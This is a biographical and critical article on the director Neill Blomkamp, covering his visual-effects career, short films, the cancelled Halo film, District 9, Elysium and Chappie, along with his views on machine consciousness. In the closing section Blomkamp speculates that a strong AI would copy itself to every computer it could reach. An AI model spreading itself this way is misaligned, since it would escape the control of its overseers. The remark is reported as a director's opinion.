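# Neill Blomkamp: from visual effects artist to science-fiction director

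## Visual effects work, short films and the cancelled Halo film, 1979 to 2007

Neill Blomkamp (born in Johannesburg on 17 September 1979) is a South African-born Canadian film director who trained as a 3D animator and made his name with *District 9* (2009), a science-fiction film about alien refugees in a Johannesburg slum. It cost $30 million, took about $210 million worldwide and earned four Academy Award nominations, including one for best picture. The Los Angeles Times called it the surprise film of 2009 in *‘District 9’ director Neill Blomkamp says no to Hollywood*. It was his first feature, and he was 29 when it opened. He had spent about a decade in Vancouver making visual effects (VFX) and directing commercials and short films in which robots and aliens appear in ordinary places.

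### From Johannesburg to Vancouver

Blomkamp grew up in the last years of apartheid, South Africa's system of legal racial segregation, and in interviews he mostly treats it as material for his films. He told One Guy's Opinion, in *Neill Blomkamp and Sharlto Copley on “District 9”*, that Johannesburg interested him more the further he got from it, until one day he wanted to combine the city with the science fiction he loved.

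Blomkamp's parents gave him a computer when he was 14, and he began trying out special effects on it. At 16 he met Sharlto Copley, who had a production company called Deadtime. Copley let him use the company's computers, and in return Blomkamp did 3D work for Copley's pitches. Years later Blomkamp cast him as the lead in *District 9*.

Sources differ on whether Blomkamp was 17 or 18 when he moved to Vancouver with his family. *District 9: From South Africa by way of Canada*, in the Canadian trade magazine Playback, gives 18, while Rotten Tomatoes' *Neill Blomkamp talks District 9* (2009) and SF Encyclopedia's *Blomkamp, Neill* give 17. Blomkamp says he lived in Johannesburg until he was 17 and left in 1997. He turned 18 that September, so the accounts may differ by only a few months.

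Blomkamp took a one-year course in 3D animation and visual effects at Vancouver Film School, which lists him among its 1998 graduates (Vancouver Film School, 2009). He went straight to work that year as an effects artist at Rainmaker, a Vancouver effects company. He worked in computer-generated imagery (CGI), in which artists build, animate and light digital 3D models, and a computer then calculates the finished frames, a step called rendering. His early credits as a 3D animator are all in television: *Stargate SG-1*, *First Wave* and *Mercy Point* in 1998, then *Aftershock: Earthquake in New York* in 1999. He was lead animator on the series *Dark Angel* (2000) and lead 3D animator on the feature *3000 Miles to Graceland* (2001).

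In 2002 he and four partners launched their own company, The Embassy Visual Effects. Nancy Mott, who worked with him there and at Rainmaker, told Playback that he always had projects of his own on the side, and that the short films he showed the staff made them laugh hard. He was also starting to direct commercials, and Spy Films in Toronto represented him.

### How a robot gets into a street

*Tetra Vaal* (2004) is a mock advertisement for a robot police officer that patrols the slums of Johannesburg. Blomkamp directed, produced and edited it. The film places a CGI robot in footage of a real street, and the effect depends on viewers being unable to see where the two were combined. It circulated online as a showcase for The Embassy's work and later became the starting point for Blomkamp's feature *Chappie* (2015).

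The first job in a shot like that is to match the camera. Software tracks fixed details in the footage, such as the corner of a wall or a stone in the road, and uses the way they shift against one another to work out the camera's position and direction in each frame. This gives the artists a virtual camera that repeats the real one's movements. If the match is slightly off, the robot's feet slide on the ground.

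The next step is to animate the model. Animators can pose it by hand at key moments and let the computer fill in the frames between, trace the movements of an actor who stood in for the character during filming, or use performance capture, which bases a digital character on an actor's recorded movements and expressions. For Blomkamp's 2004 Citroën commercial, in which a car turns into a dancing robot, the team transferred the recorded dancing of the choreographer Marty Kudelka to the robot. Kudelka told New Atlas that he tried to imagine which parts of the car would bend and overlap. Copley, whose company Atomic worked on the commercial, told the Mail & Guardian that it involved no live-action shooting. This made it simpler than *Tetra Vaal* in one respect, because the animation did not have to match live footage.

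Most fakes can be spotted by their lighting. In Master Desain's *Making of Citroen C4 Runner* (2011), an Embassy artist explained how the crew recorded the light for a later Citroën spot by another director. They put a camera with a fish-eye lens on a rotating mount and photographed the whole surroundings across 10 to 12 stops of exposure. Each stop doubles the light, so the brightest exposure received roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as much light as the darkest. The merged photographs form a high dynamic range image, a 360-degree record of brightness from the shade under a car to the sky. The software uses that image as its source of light, so the robot's metal reflects the street it is supposed to be standing in. Winston Helgason, The Embassy's president, told Creative Bloq in *The art of robotics* that with this data and a few extra lights, his artists could light a scene in minutes. He attributed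 the realism to knowing how light behaves on metal and adding a great deal of detail to the model.

The last step is compositing, which layers the rendered robot into the footage. The compositor cuts out anything that passes in front of the robot, adds its shadow to the ground, and matches its blur and video noise to its surroundings. On *District 9*, an actor in a grey suit stood in for the aliens, so the compositors also had to erase him. According to a booklet from Image Engine (2014), the Vancouver studio that made the aliens, the crew shot nearly every take again without the actor to provide the missing background, and the studio built tools to copy the grain of each type of camera.

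A hand-held camera makes tracking much harder. Image Engine's producer on *District 9* recalled that hardly any shots came from a fixed camera, so the film needed a huge amount of tracking. Blomkamp wanted the hand-held look anyway. According to one of the studio's executives, he said the film should look as if a BBC crew had gone to Johannesburg and happened to catch the events. Viewers know from news footage what it looks like when a camera operator reacts slightly late. If the robot is half out of frame, or the camera is struggling to focus on it, the shot looks unplanned, whereas viewers are more likely to inspect a perfectly framed robot. One of the *District 9* camera crew explained in Digital Media World's *District 9 Walking with Aliens* that they left in the snap zooms, focus mistakes and burnt-out highlights that an editor would normally remove. Noise and blur probably also help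 hide small faults in the effects, because they affect the real and computer-generated parts of the image alike.

Blomkamp also chose subjects that suited computer graphics. In FlickFilosopher's *more from Neill Blomkamp on ‘District 9’* (2009), he explained that hard, shell-like surfaces look photographic sooner than soft ones, that dust helps, and that harsh African sunlight with hard shadows works better than a room full of fluorescent lamps. He estimated that levitating jellyfish would have taken three to five times as long to develop. He was talking about aliens, but his points apply even more to a metal policeman in the Johannesburg sun.

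### Three more shorts

Blomkamp told Cole Haddon, in *Director Neill Blomkamp Talks District 9... And District 10?*, that he made his shorts between commercials to mess around with ideas. The most important was *Alive in Joburg* (2005), a six-minute mockumentary in which Johannesburg residents complain to the camera about aliens stranded in their city. It uses interviews, news footage and hand-held camerawork. Blomkamp asked Carlo Trulli, the president of Spy Films, to pay for it, and by his own account had no marketing purpose in mind.

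Some of the complaints in the film are genuine. Blomkamp asked black South Africans about the Zimbabweans crossing the border to escape their country's collapse, then edited the replies into a film about extraterrestrials. "Those answers were real," he said in the FlickFilosopher interview. The unacted resentment adds more to the film's credibility than any lighting technique, but it is also uncomfortable to watch because it was directed at real people. Trulli saw the short as an allegory of apartheid. Blomkamp accepts that reading but has always cited the later migration as well, and he drew on both for *District 9*, the feature that grew from the short.

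*Tempbot* (2006), from a script by Mark Fitzloff, is lighter. A robot assigned to an ordinary office job tries to make sense of cubicle life. Short of the Week's *Tempbot* (2016) calls it a character study, and Geeky Nerfherder's *Short Films by Neill Blomkamp* (2013) compares it to *Office Space*, the 1999 comedy about bored programmers.

Blomkamp made *Yellow* (2006) for Adidas, which gave several directors a color each and commissioned short films in response. His is about an android that escapes from the facility where it was made and hides among ordinary people. The Portland Mercury called it "Blade Runner by way of John Woo". None of his features grew from either of these two shorts, although he returned to the subject of a machine trying to live among people in *Chappie*.

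### The Halo film

Microsoft published *Halo*, a series of science-fiction shooting games about an armored super-soldier called Master Chief, for its Xbox console. The first two games had brought in more than $600 million, and Microsoft wanted a film that it could control. *Why the Halo Movie Failed to Launch* (2012), an extract in Wired from Jamie Russell's book *Generation Xbox*, reports that the company paid the novelist and screenwriter Alex Garland $1 million for a script. On 6 June 2005 its agents sent actors in Master Chief armor to deliver the script and a sheet of terms to the Hollywood studios, which had a few hours to decide. Microsoft reportedly wanted $10 million against 15 percent of the box-office gross. Most studios declined immediately. Microsoft had hoped that Universal and Fox would bid against each other, but they talked by phone and made a joint offer, under which Universal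 would take the United States and Fox the rest of the world.

Peter Jackson, the director of *The Lord of the Rings*, joined the Halo film as a producer. Its first director, Guillermo del Toro, left to make *Hellboy II*. Blomkamp had signed with a Hollywood agent in about 2005, and in 2006 the agent sent his commercials and shorts to Mary Parent, who was putting the film together at Universal. She passed them on to Jackson, who liked them, and Blomkamp flew to New Zealand and got the job at 26. According to Russell, the studios also agreed because Jackson's fee already ran to several million dollars and an unknown director was cheap. Russell also reports that Microsoft was unhappy with the choice.

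Blomkamp moved to New Zealand and worked on designs with Weta Workshop, Jackson's props and physical effects company. Jackson told Geoff Boucher (2009), in *Peter Jackson: Movie fans are ‘fed up with the lack of original ideas’*, that this work lasted three or four months, while Blomkamp has said both five and six months.

The Halo project ended in October 2006. Film Threat's *Fox and Universal Say “Hell No!” to “Halo”* (2006) printed an account by Jackson's agent, Ken Kamins, on 20 October. Kamins said that just before a large payment was due, Universal, speaking for both studios, told the filmmakers that the film would not go forward unless they significantly reduced their deals. By his account, they refused and the studios pulled out. At the end of the month, Jackson and his partner Fran Walsh issued a statement postponing the film indefinitely and supporting Blomkamp's vision of it.

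On 20 October BetaNews' *Universal, Fox Pull Out of 'Halo' Movie* (2006) had also reported a rumor that the cost had risen past $135 million. Jackson later told Engadget (2009) that the budget had nothing to do with the collapse and that the studios had never formally approved the film. He blamed internal politics at Fox and Universal, and in 2009 Blomkamp did too. Both men had an obvious interest in not being blamed for overspending. But the demand Kamins described was about shares of the income, and Blomkamp later gave Russell a similar explanation, saying that Microsoft was taking a large cut, Jackson was taking another, and two studios had to divide the rest. Under its reported asking terms, Microsoft would have received $45 million from a film that took $300 million in cinemas before anyone else had a share. That split looks bad for the studios even without a higher budget, which would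 have reduced their return further.

"Rothman hated me," Blomkamp said of Tom Rothman, then Fox's co-chairman. He thought the executives disliked the gritty film he had in mind, full of blurry video feeds and radio chatter. He called Fox "just a crappy studio" and said he would never work with it again unless he got an ungodly fee and absolute control. A year later he gave *Wired* a milder account, quoted by JoBlo, in which he said Rothman probably thought he was too young and inexperienced. That would have been a reasonable concern, since Blomkamp was 26, had never directed a feature and had more than $100 million to spend.

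### Halo: Landfall came after the collapse

Blomkamp eventually directed three live-action *Halo* shorts, later joined as *Halo: Landfall*. Profiles confuse the order of the shorts and the feature project. The SF Encyclopedia entry says the shorts led to Jackson's offer of the feature, while Den of Geek's *Halo: The Neill Blomkamp Movie We Never Got to See* mentions a short he made during development, apparently out of frustration at the slow progress.

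The dates rule out the first version. Microsoft named Blomkamp as the film's director in a statement that Simon Carless (2006) reported on 9 August 2006, and the studios withdrew that October. The first short, *Arms Race*, appeared on 10 July 2007, according to the fan encyclopedia Halopedia. *Combat* followed on 27 August, and *Last One Standing* on 24 September, hours before the game *Halo 3* went on sale. Microsoft released the seven-minute combined version on 26 October 2007, a year after the feature collapsed.

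The shorts' release dates don't show when Blomkamp shot them, so they don't rule out the Den of Geek version. Weta Workshop built the weapons, armor and working Warthog, the game's four-wheel-drive assault vehicle, that appear in the shorts. Russell writes that Weta was making them for the feature and that Blomkamp "eventually" used them to film the shorts; a Microsoft executive of the time called the footage the legacy of a movie never made. Blomkamp could have shot some of it before October 2006, but more likely Weta made the props first, the feature collapsed, and he then shot the shorts as advertising for *Halo 3*. *Combat* won a Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2008, the year Blomkamp began filming *District 9*, the feature he and Jackson made in place of *Halo*.

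## District 9 and Elysium, 2007 to 2013

After the Halo film collapsed, Jackson and Blomkamp decided to make a feature-length version of *Alive in Joburg* together. QED International, an independent company, financed the $30 million production, although Alex Pappademas's Grantland article *‘Chappie’ Accidents* credits Jackson with helping to fund it and some profiles say he funded it outright. Sony's TriStar label joined as distributor for English-speaking countries and a few others after the 2007 American Film Market, a trade fair.

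Peter Jackson produced *District 9*, and his name got the film noticed. In Uproxx's *Neill Blomkamp On ‘Chappie’ And Wanting To Make A ‘District 9’ Sequel*, Blomkamp called him "my kind of guardian" and said Jackson had always insisted that nothing would happen with a sequel until Blomkamp wanted one.

The small budget suited Blomkamp. He told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to return the investors' money with a little profit and be left free to be creative. He thought hard-core science-fiction fans could probably cover the film's cost by themselves at that price.

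Blomkamp wrote the script for *District 9* with Terri Tatchell. They kept the staged interviews, alien battle suits and parallels with segregation from his short film *Alive in Joburg*. The six-minute short relied on residents complaining to a camera and had no plot, so they added a main character, a company that wants the aliens' weapons, and an alien father who is trying to get home.

### The story and the history behind it

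An alien ship stops over Johannesburg in 1982 with starving, insect-like aliens on board. The government confines them to a camp called District 9, which turns into a slum over the next 28 years. People call the aliens prawns, after the Parktown prawn, a large cricket that South Africans regard as a pest. The government then hires an arms company, Multi-National United (MNU), to move them to a new camp outside the city. MNU gives the job to Wikus van de Merwe (Copley), an awkward office worker married to the boss's daughter.

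While serving eviction notices, Wikus sprays himself in the face with a black fluid. An alien called Christopher Johnson has spent 20 years extracting it from scrap to fuel his ship. The fluid turns Wikus's left arm into an alien's. The aliens' weapons work only for their own species, so the arm makes him valuable, and his father-in-law orders MNU's scientists to harvest his organs. He escapes and hides in District 9, where Christopher offers to cure him if they can get the fluid back.

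Wikus is slow to become a hero. When he learns that the cure will take up to three years, he knocks Christopher out and tries to fly the ship himself. He turns back only near the end, in an alien battle suit, to hold off the company's mercenaries while Christopher and his son escape. In the last scene, he has completely become an alien and is in a scrapyard, making a metal flower for his wife. The remaining aliens go to the new camp.

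The title of *District 9* alludes to District Six, an inner-city area of Cape Town. The apartheid government declared it whites-only in 1966 and then removed 60,000 people to the Cape Flats, about 25 km away. Evictions continued after apartheid, and the authorities had more recently tried to move people from Joe Slovo, a Cape Town shack settlement, to temporary housing in Delft. Blomkamp had already recorded hostility to migrants for the short. In May 2008, the year of the shoot, that hostility turned into riots, as South Africans in Alexandra and other townships clashed with people from elsewhere in Africa.

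### Making the film

Blomkamp shot in Chiawelo, a poor part of Soweto, while the government was moving its residents into subsidised housing. The shacks on screen are real. He filmed mainly in June and July because he wanted the bare look of a Johannesburg winter, which he compared to Chernobyl. When the crew filmed again in December, rain had turned the area green and they had to cut plants back.

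District 9 opens as a documentary, with news reports, interviews about Wikus with experts and colleagues, and a camera crew following him from door to door. It then includes scenes that no crew could have filmed, such as Christopher alone with his friends, searching a dump for alien technology. Blomkamp never explains the switch. The cinematographer, Trent Opaloch, shot the drama on nine Red One digital cameras that belonged to Peter Jackson, and used smaller Sony cameras for the documentary and surveillance footage. Both the drama and the documentary footage have a hand-held style, which probably makes the switch less noticeable.

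Copley had never acted in a feature before. He improvised much of Wikus's dialogue, which suits a character who is out of his depth and talking to a camera. Improvisation produces a lot of footage. The post-production team had expected about an hour and a half of Red footage a day but sometimes received five hours. The total came to 120 terabytes.

Jason Cope, in a grey suit, played Christopher and the other aliens so that Copley had someone to react to while improvising. Image Engine's animators fitted digital aliens to Cope's performance. The only physical aliens in District 9 are the ones on the operating tables in MNU's laboratory. Cope also appears without the suit as a television correspondent.

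Weta Workshop designed the creatures. Tatchell said Blomkamp had made things harder for himself by choosing a scary, hard, warrior-like alien that was neither appealing nor cute. Blomkamp would have liked them to look less human, but he thought audiences couldn't empathise with something that lacked a face and a roughly human shape. Weta Digital, Jackson's effects company, was busy with *Avatar*, so Blomkamp gave the work on the aliens to Image Engine in Vancouver, where he expected to make more films and could get a tax credit. He called it "a bit of a gamble", since the studio had never handled a job that large. Weta Digital still made the mothership, and Blomkamp's old company, The Embassy, made the battle suit.

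### Reception

Sony advertised *District 9* with "humans only" signs at bus stops and a telephone number for reporting non-humans. About 33,000 people called the number in two weeks, and 2,500 of them left messages. The film opened in the United States on 14 August 2009 and earned $37.4 million in its first weekend. According to Sony's figures in the Los Angeles Times' *‘District 9’ lays down the law to men while ‘Time Traveler’s Wife’* (2009), 64 percent of the audience was male and 57 percent was over 25.

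The Numbers, a box-office database, lists a worldwide gross of $212.5 million for *District 9* (2009), including $115.6 million from the United States and Canada. Box Office Mojo lists $210.8 million. Cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales and the distributor has to pay for advertising, so neither figure is profit. Still, the film grossed seven times its budget, much more than Blomkamp had said he needed.

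*District 9* was nominated for four Academy Awards, for best picture, adapted screenplay, film editing and visual effects, but won none. The screenplay counted as adapted because the Academy treated *Alive in Joburg* as its source, although the feature never mentions the short. Roger Ebert gave the film three stars out of four and complained that it ended in a standard shoot-out. That is a reasonable objection to the last half hour, but it hasn't hurt the film's standing much. Mathai (2026), in *A First-Time Director's Sci-Fi Movie With No Stars Earned A Best Picture*, still ranks it among the best of modern Hollywood.

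### The portrayal of Nigerians

A gang of Nigerians also lives in District 9, where they sell weapons and run prostitutes for alien customers. Their leader, Obesandjo, believes he can acquire the aliens' powers by eating their flesh, so he tries to cut off Wikus's arm to eat it. His name is nearly the same as that of Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria's president until 2007.

Hakeem Kae-Kazim, a Nigerian-born British actor who had appeared in *Hotel Rwanda*, complained about *District 9* on Facebook within two weeks of its release. He told Channel24 (*Actor slams District 9*, 2009) that audiences would think all Africans were like the film's "blood-suckers and prostitutes", and that the continent could not risk this with the football World Cup coming to South Africa the next year.

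Nigeria's information minister, Dora Akunyili, saw *District 9* at a private screening on 16 September. By that Saturday, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nigerian official rails against District 9* (2009), she had told cinemas in Abuja, the capital, to stop showing it. She had also written to Sony to demand an apology and the removal of all references to Nigeria and Obasanjo. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline describes a wider order for the national censors' board to confiscate the film and ask every cinema to withdraw it.

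Sony's representative in South Africa told the Associated Press that it had no comment and was waiting to hear from the head office in Los Angeles, ABC30 reported. Eugene Khumbanyiwa, the Malawian actor who plays Obesandjo, told the BBC that the Nigerians in the cast hadn't seemed worried and that people shouldn't take the film so literally. "It's not like Nigerians do eat aliens," he said. "Aliens don't even exist in the first place." His reply didn't address Akunyili's worry that the film would support what many people already believed about Nigerians and crime.

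Blomkamp replied in December, in the Los Angeles Times interview. He said the Nigerians' anger was "fair enough because I directly named them", and that they didn't come off well. He then defended the portrayal as part of the satire and called the conflict "a South African thing".

The satire defence works for the rest of the film. When residents tell the camera that the aliens are dirty thieves, viewers can compare this with the alien Christopher, a patient and careful father, and see that the speakers are prejudiced. Blomkamp offers no such comparison for the Nigerians. They do on screen exactly what a xenophobe would accuse them of, and no Nigerian character outside the gang contradicts the stereotype. The Nigerian-American writer Teju Cole found their "one-dimensionality" striking even in a fable. He thought it might deliberately reflect South African feeling about foreigners, or might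 simply be an oversight.

Academics have taken different sides. In September 2009 a scholar writing about *District 9* on a Swarthmore College blog reported very positive reactions from fellow Africanists, and thought some of the condemnation was out of proportion to what he considered a minor part of the film. He pointed out that violent crime and muti murders, in which killers take body parts for use in traditional medicine, do happen in South Africa, even if the reporting is sensational. But he conceded that the warlord could have been more rounded, with less lip-smacking over Wikus's arm. *Theorizing Afrophobia Beyond Apartheid* reads the film through the attacks on black African immigrants that have persisted since the 1990s, and finds in it a vaguer culture of aversion that has replaced the old racial hatreds. On that reading the film is useful evidence about xenophobia, even though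 Blomkamp seems to have reproduced some of the prejudice himself in his portrayal of the Nigerians.

### Elysium and the bigger budget

In the same December 2009 interview, Blomkamp said he had already turned down big-budget Hollywood films because, as his interviewer had suggested, studios spending more than $100 million prefer remakes, sequels and adaptations. His next film, *Elysium* (2013), cost about $115 million, or $120 million according to The Numbers' *Elysium (2013)*.

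With *Elysium*, Blomkamp didn't entirely abandon his objection to what studios want in exchange for their money. The film was an original story that he wrote alone. Media Rights Capital, an independent company, took the project to the studios in January 2011, and Sony bought it after its executives saw his designs. But *Elysium* was a bigger financial risk than *District 9*, because science-fiction fans alone couldn't cover its cost. In *Q&A with Director Neill Blomkamp*, he told Tarlach that if a $100 million film failed, it would be harder to make another risky one.

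Blomkamp took more risks with the casting of Elysium than with its budget. He offered the lead to Ninja, of the South African rap group Die Antwoord, and then to Eminem, who would only film in Detroit. Matt Damon was his third choice.

Damon plays Max, a factory worker on parole in the Los Angeles of 2154. Earth is poor, crowded and polluted, and the rich have moved to Elysium, a space station where machines called Med-Bays can heal any disease. Max receives a lethal dose of radiation at work and has five days to live. A smuggler named Spider promises him a flight to the station if he steals data from a rich man's brain. The data turns out to be a program that can restart Elysium's computers. Max dies running it, and the system then registers everyone on Earth as a citizen. Ships full of Med-Bays set off to treat them.

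### Building a ring and a police force

Elysium is a torus, a giant wheel whose rotation presses people against the inside of the rim much as gravity would. The design began with drawings by Syd Mead, a concept artist on *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film whose images Blomkamp says he has never forgotten. Image Engine, now the lead effects studio, then had to work out how anyone could have built it. According to Image Engine's *Elysium Case Study*, the artists kept most of the outer panels small enough to have been transported from Earth and gave the underside scaffolding like an oil rig's. They based the landscape on aerial views of Malibu and Bel Air, and Blomkamp specified the distance between the mansions and the number of trees. The finished environment contained more than 3 trillion polygons, the flat facets that make up a digital surface, and took more than a year of post-production.

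For the Earth scenes in *Elysium*, Blomkamp returned to the method of *District 9* and filmed in a real, filthy place, a huge rubbish dump outside Mexico City. Helicopters stood in for the spacecraft. They blew real dust around, gave the camera crew something to follow, and showed the lighting artists how the sun fell on a large machine in that spot. The compositors then had the unpleasant job of replacing each helicopter with a digital ship. The shots in open space are entirely computer-generated, but they also contain a camera operator's mistakes. The effects team replayed the animation and followed the ships with a motion-tracked camera, so that the virtual camera would bounce and lag behind them.

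Performers in grey suits stood in for the robots that police Earth and Elysium, as they had for the aliens in *District 9*. Image Engine's animators traced the performers' movements and then corrected them by hand, because a person bends in ways that a machine with fixed hinges can't. The basic robot had 686 controls, including ones for individual pistons and cables. It had no facial expressions, so the designers added small panels, sensors and tools that pop out when something happens nearby. The painters started with a factory-new robot and added scratches, oil and sun damage, making the robots on Earth scruffier than those on Elysium.

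Spider's people surgically attach a powered exoskeleton to Max because the radiation has made him too weak to carry out the theft. Weta Workshop built the suit, and Blomkamp says he sketched it by hand, as he does with nearly all his vehicles and weapons. He told Tarlach that he was obsessed with transhumanism, the use of technology to extend the human body, but that the film was about the gap between rich and poor. One way to show that gap, he said, is that the rich can afford to modify themselves. The Med-Bays fit this description, and Max's suit is a poor man's version installed by criminals.

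### What Blomkamp thought went wrong

*Elysium* grossed more than *District 9* but was less successful. According to The Numbers, it took $286.2 million worldwide, about two-thirds of it from outside the United States and Canada, but that was only 2.4 times its listed budget. Its American opening weekend of $29.8 million was lower than *District 9*'s. One published estimate put its net profit at $18 million. On Rotten Tomatoes, 64 percent of its reviews were favorable, compared with 90 percent for *District 9*. Cinema audiences seem to have been less disappointed than critics, since those polled by CinemaScore gave both films a B.

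Blomkamp agreed with the critics of *Elysium*. While promoting *Chappie* in 2015, he told Uproxx that he had executed the costumes, sets and effects of *Elysium* very well but that "the script just wasn't there". He still loved the idea of rich people living on a ring above a ruined Earth, and almost wanted to go back and make the film correctly. He said he finds concepts as interesting as stories, while most people prefer stories, and that he had paid attention to the wrong part. ScreenCrush quotes a later, blunter remark that the film "wasn't actually that good".

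The ending seems to support his diagnosis. The film sets up a conflict over who gets medicine and who may cross a border, then settles it by uploading a file. The Med-Bays and the ships to carry them were apparently ready all along, so the rich don't have to give anything up.

### Are these political films?

In Grantland, Pappademas accuses Blomkamp of using apartheid, immigration and poverty as scenery while refusing to take a position on them. He notes that people in Soweto who would probably never see *District 9* in a cinema rented out their homes to represent squalor, and he suggests that a director who wants to be apolitical should set his films on Mars. He also dislikes the plots of both films, in which a white man suffers what a despised group suffers, takes up weapons on its behalf and becomes its savior. He argues that *District 9* treats turning into a member of that group as a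 horror worse than death.

Blomkamp tends to avoid presenting his films as political. In 2013 he told Tarlach that he didn't want to push a message, and that *District 9* wasn't meant to tell people apartheid was bad, since that was fairly obvious. Yet he promoted *Elysium* by saying, "This isn't science fiction. This is today." He explained his view most fully in *Neill Blomkamp's futurist fixation*, an interview with Taylor (2015) for the magazine Dazed. "People don't come out of theatres and join political movements," he said, adding that there were a million better ways to change the planet than making a film.

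He may well be right about that, but it doesn't answer Pappademas and Akunyili, who objected to how the films treat the people in them. A film can treat people badly without changing a single vote. Blomkamp also told Taylor that hundreds of films on a single topic might slowly "push the needle" in one direction. If so, one more film about Nigerian gangsters pushes it slightly too, which is close to Kae-Kazim's worry.

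Pappademas is less convincing about *District 9* as a whole. The aliens are never liberated, by a white savior or anyone else. Christopher and his son get away, but the authorities move the rest to the new camp as planned, even though the press exposes MNU's experiments. Wikus's change isn't simply a horror either, since he behaves better as he becomes less human, and the aliens treat him more kindly than his employers do. The film takes a definite and rather bleak political view, even if Blomkamp prefers to call it something else, in showing a government that hands its evictions to an arms company and a scandal that fails to stop them.

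The savior charge fits *Elysium* much better, as Max's death frees the whole planet. Even so, Brooker (2013), reviewing the film for Times Higher Education in *Elysium, directed by Neill Blomkamp*, found that it had much to say about inequality and oppression despite its clichés. The first hour supports this view, with its factory, robot police and shuttles of migrants shot down on the way to a hospital. The politics are weak at the end, when the story has to address these problems. Blomkamp has said that he was captivated by the ring and neglected the script, which probably explains the weakness better than any wish to avoid the subject.

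## Chappie and Blomkamp's views on machine consciousness, 2013 to 2017

Blomkamp thought of *Chappie*, his third feature, while he was still making *Elysium*. He recalled in Gulf News' *'Chappie' director Blomkamp driven to taking risks* that he was sitting in his home office at three in the morning, wondering what would happen if someone wiped the mind of a robot like the one in his short *Tetra Vaal* and let the rappers of Die Antwoord raise it. He and Tatchell wrote the script in two weeks. The robot seems to predate the idea of having Die Antwoord raise it, since Weta Workshop had drawn designs for it in 2009 and 2010, according to fxguide's *The practical and digital tech behind Chappie*.

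Blomkamp didn't particularly want to film in South Africa again. At a New York press conference that Collider transcribed, he said he had tried setting a draft in North America, but the rappers seemed out of place there. He shot in Johannesburg from late October 2013 and then gave minor characters, such as soldiers and helicopter pilots, American voices to make the film less South African.

### A mind in a police robot

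In *Chappie* (2015), an arms company called Tetravaal supplies Johannesburg with robot police officers called Scouts. The film's financiers thought this was satire, but Blomkamp told a press conference that about 96 percent of South Africans would probably think it was a good idea, because nobody can bribe a robot.

The Scouts' designer, Deon Wilson (Dev Patel), writes a program at home that he believes will let a machine think and feel. His boss (Sigourney Weaver) won't let him test it, so he steals a damaged Scout that the company is about to destroy. Three gangsters kidnap him on the way home. Ninja and Yolandi of Die Antwoord play two of them, using their own names. The gangsters want a robot for a robbery, and Deon installs his program in the Scout while they watch.

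The robot wakes up frightened and knowing nothing. Yolandi names him Chappie and mothers him, and Deon tells him not to harm anyone. Ninja gets round this by telling him that knives only send people to sleep.

Chappie's battery has fused to his damaged body and will run out in five days. Deon says he can't move Chappie to another body, because nobody knows what consciousness is and it isn't data that can be copied. Chappie researches the problem online and finds a way to do it by adapting a helmet that Deon's rival, Vincent Moore (Hugh Jackman), uses to control a huge war machine called the Moose. After Vincent fatally wounds Deon in an attack with the Moose, Chappie transfers Deon's mind to a spare robot, and Deon then transfers Chappie's. The Moose has also killed Yolandi, but Chappie had earlier tested the helmet on her and saved the copy of her mind on a flash drive. In the last scene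 he loads it into a robot with her face.

The film treats Yolandi's return as a rescue like Deon's, which is odd. Chappie copied her before she died and could have switched the copy on while she was still alive. There would then have been two Yolandis, and it's hard to see why the original's death would turn the copy into her. The same doubt applies to Deon, but his old body dies as the new one starts, so the question doesn't come up in the plot. The new Yolandi shouldn't remember anything after the copy was made, including her own death, but the film ends when her eyes open and doesn't show what she remembers.

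### Turning Copley into a robot

Chappie appears in about 1,000 of the film's 1,300 effects shots, according to Computer Graphics World's *Creative Robot* (2015), and is on screen for nearly 70 minutes. Copley acted the part on location with the other actors, wearing a grey suit, and Image Engine placed the digital robot over him in the footage. Copley later had a shirt made with the crew's names on it and said that more than 200 people had been involved. Image Engine's *Chappie Case Study* says around 200, counting all the visual effects artists and production staff as well as the animators.

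In The Art of VFX's *CHAPPIE*, effects supervisor Chris Harvey said the animators had posed the robot by hand throughout, using Copley's movements in the footage as their guide, and denied early reports that the film used performance capture. Harvey told Computer Graphics World that cleaning up captured data would have taken about as long as animating by hand. Capture would have made sense with 10 or 30 robots in a scene, but this film had one main character. Without capture, Blomkamp, who shoots very fast, also didn't have to wait for anyone to calibrate a ring of cameras.

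Weta Workshop normally built a physical model and the effects studio copied it, but for *Chappie*, Image Engine made the digital robot first and Weta 3D-printed props to match. Blomkamp and Harvey banned ball joints, partly because a police robot needs strong joints that each turn on a single axis, so the shoulder alone has three of them. Copley wore a chest piece the size of Chappie's, which stopped him from moving in ways the robot couldn't and gave the other actors something the right size to hug.

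In the early designs, Chappie's face was a screen that might have shown emoticons. Weta was packing the finished model for shipping when Blomkamp asked for something more human, and a designer drew a visor within a few hours. Chappie still had no mouth, and his eyes were fixed lights, so the animators relied on his ears and the bars at his brow and chin for facial expression. When Copley moved only his eyes, they turned Chappie's whole head, and in quiet moments they made the head twitch as an eye might.

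Harvey told Cass in *Q&A* that "an army of people" then did nothing but remove Copley from the footage. If another actor passed in front of him, the compositors sometimes had to rebuild that actor too, including any moving tattoos, and one such shot took nearly two months. Blomkamp also insisted that no test audience see Copley, so the studio put a rough Chappie into every shot within about two months of the end of filming.

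This work depends on viewers reading feelings into Chappie's two ears and brow. In *The Revealingly Flawed AI of "Chappie"*, published in the magazine Discover, Powell pointed out that children will happily accept a sock with button eyes as alive, but added that this isn't an effective way to build an AI.

### What Blomkamp said in 2015

Blomkamp talked about machine minds in many interviews around the release of *Chappie* in March 2015. He told Taylor that he had been convinced AI was possible when he started the film, but was no longer sure about the kind predicted by Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist who expects machines to take control of human destiny by 2045. He saw "a lot of promises and not a lot of results". When Taylor asked what had put him off, he said it was more about getting older, and that things get muddy "when you cross over into God's work".

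Blomkamp used "weak AI" to mean a system that follows a list of yes-or-no rules, however complicated. Strong AI, in his view, would be like a person and could have a thought nobody had had before, or write a poem. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the two terms in 1980, used them differently. For Searle, strong AI was the claim that a computer running the right program would really have a mind. Blomkamp's definition combines having a mind with being original.

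Blomkamp told Taylor that strong AI, if it ever arrived, would be nothing like Chappie. It would live on servers and copy itself to every computer it could reach. If it wanted a body, it would probably choose the most efficient one, which wouldn't look human.

At the New York press conference, Blomkamp argued that nothing in physics rules out a sentient machine. Evolution had turned what is essentially carbon and water into something that thinks and is conscious. He reasoned that matter can therefore be conscious if it is arranged the right way, and that someone who understood the arrangement could build a larger brain, or one out of silicon. But he had also doubted that consciousness is simply electrical current running through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, saying, "I think it isn't that, by the way." He similarly told Powell that there might be more to consciousness than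 a set of equations could state.

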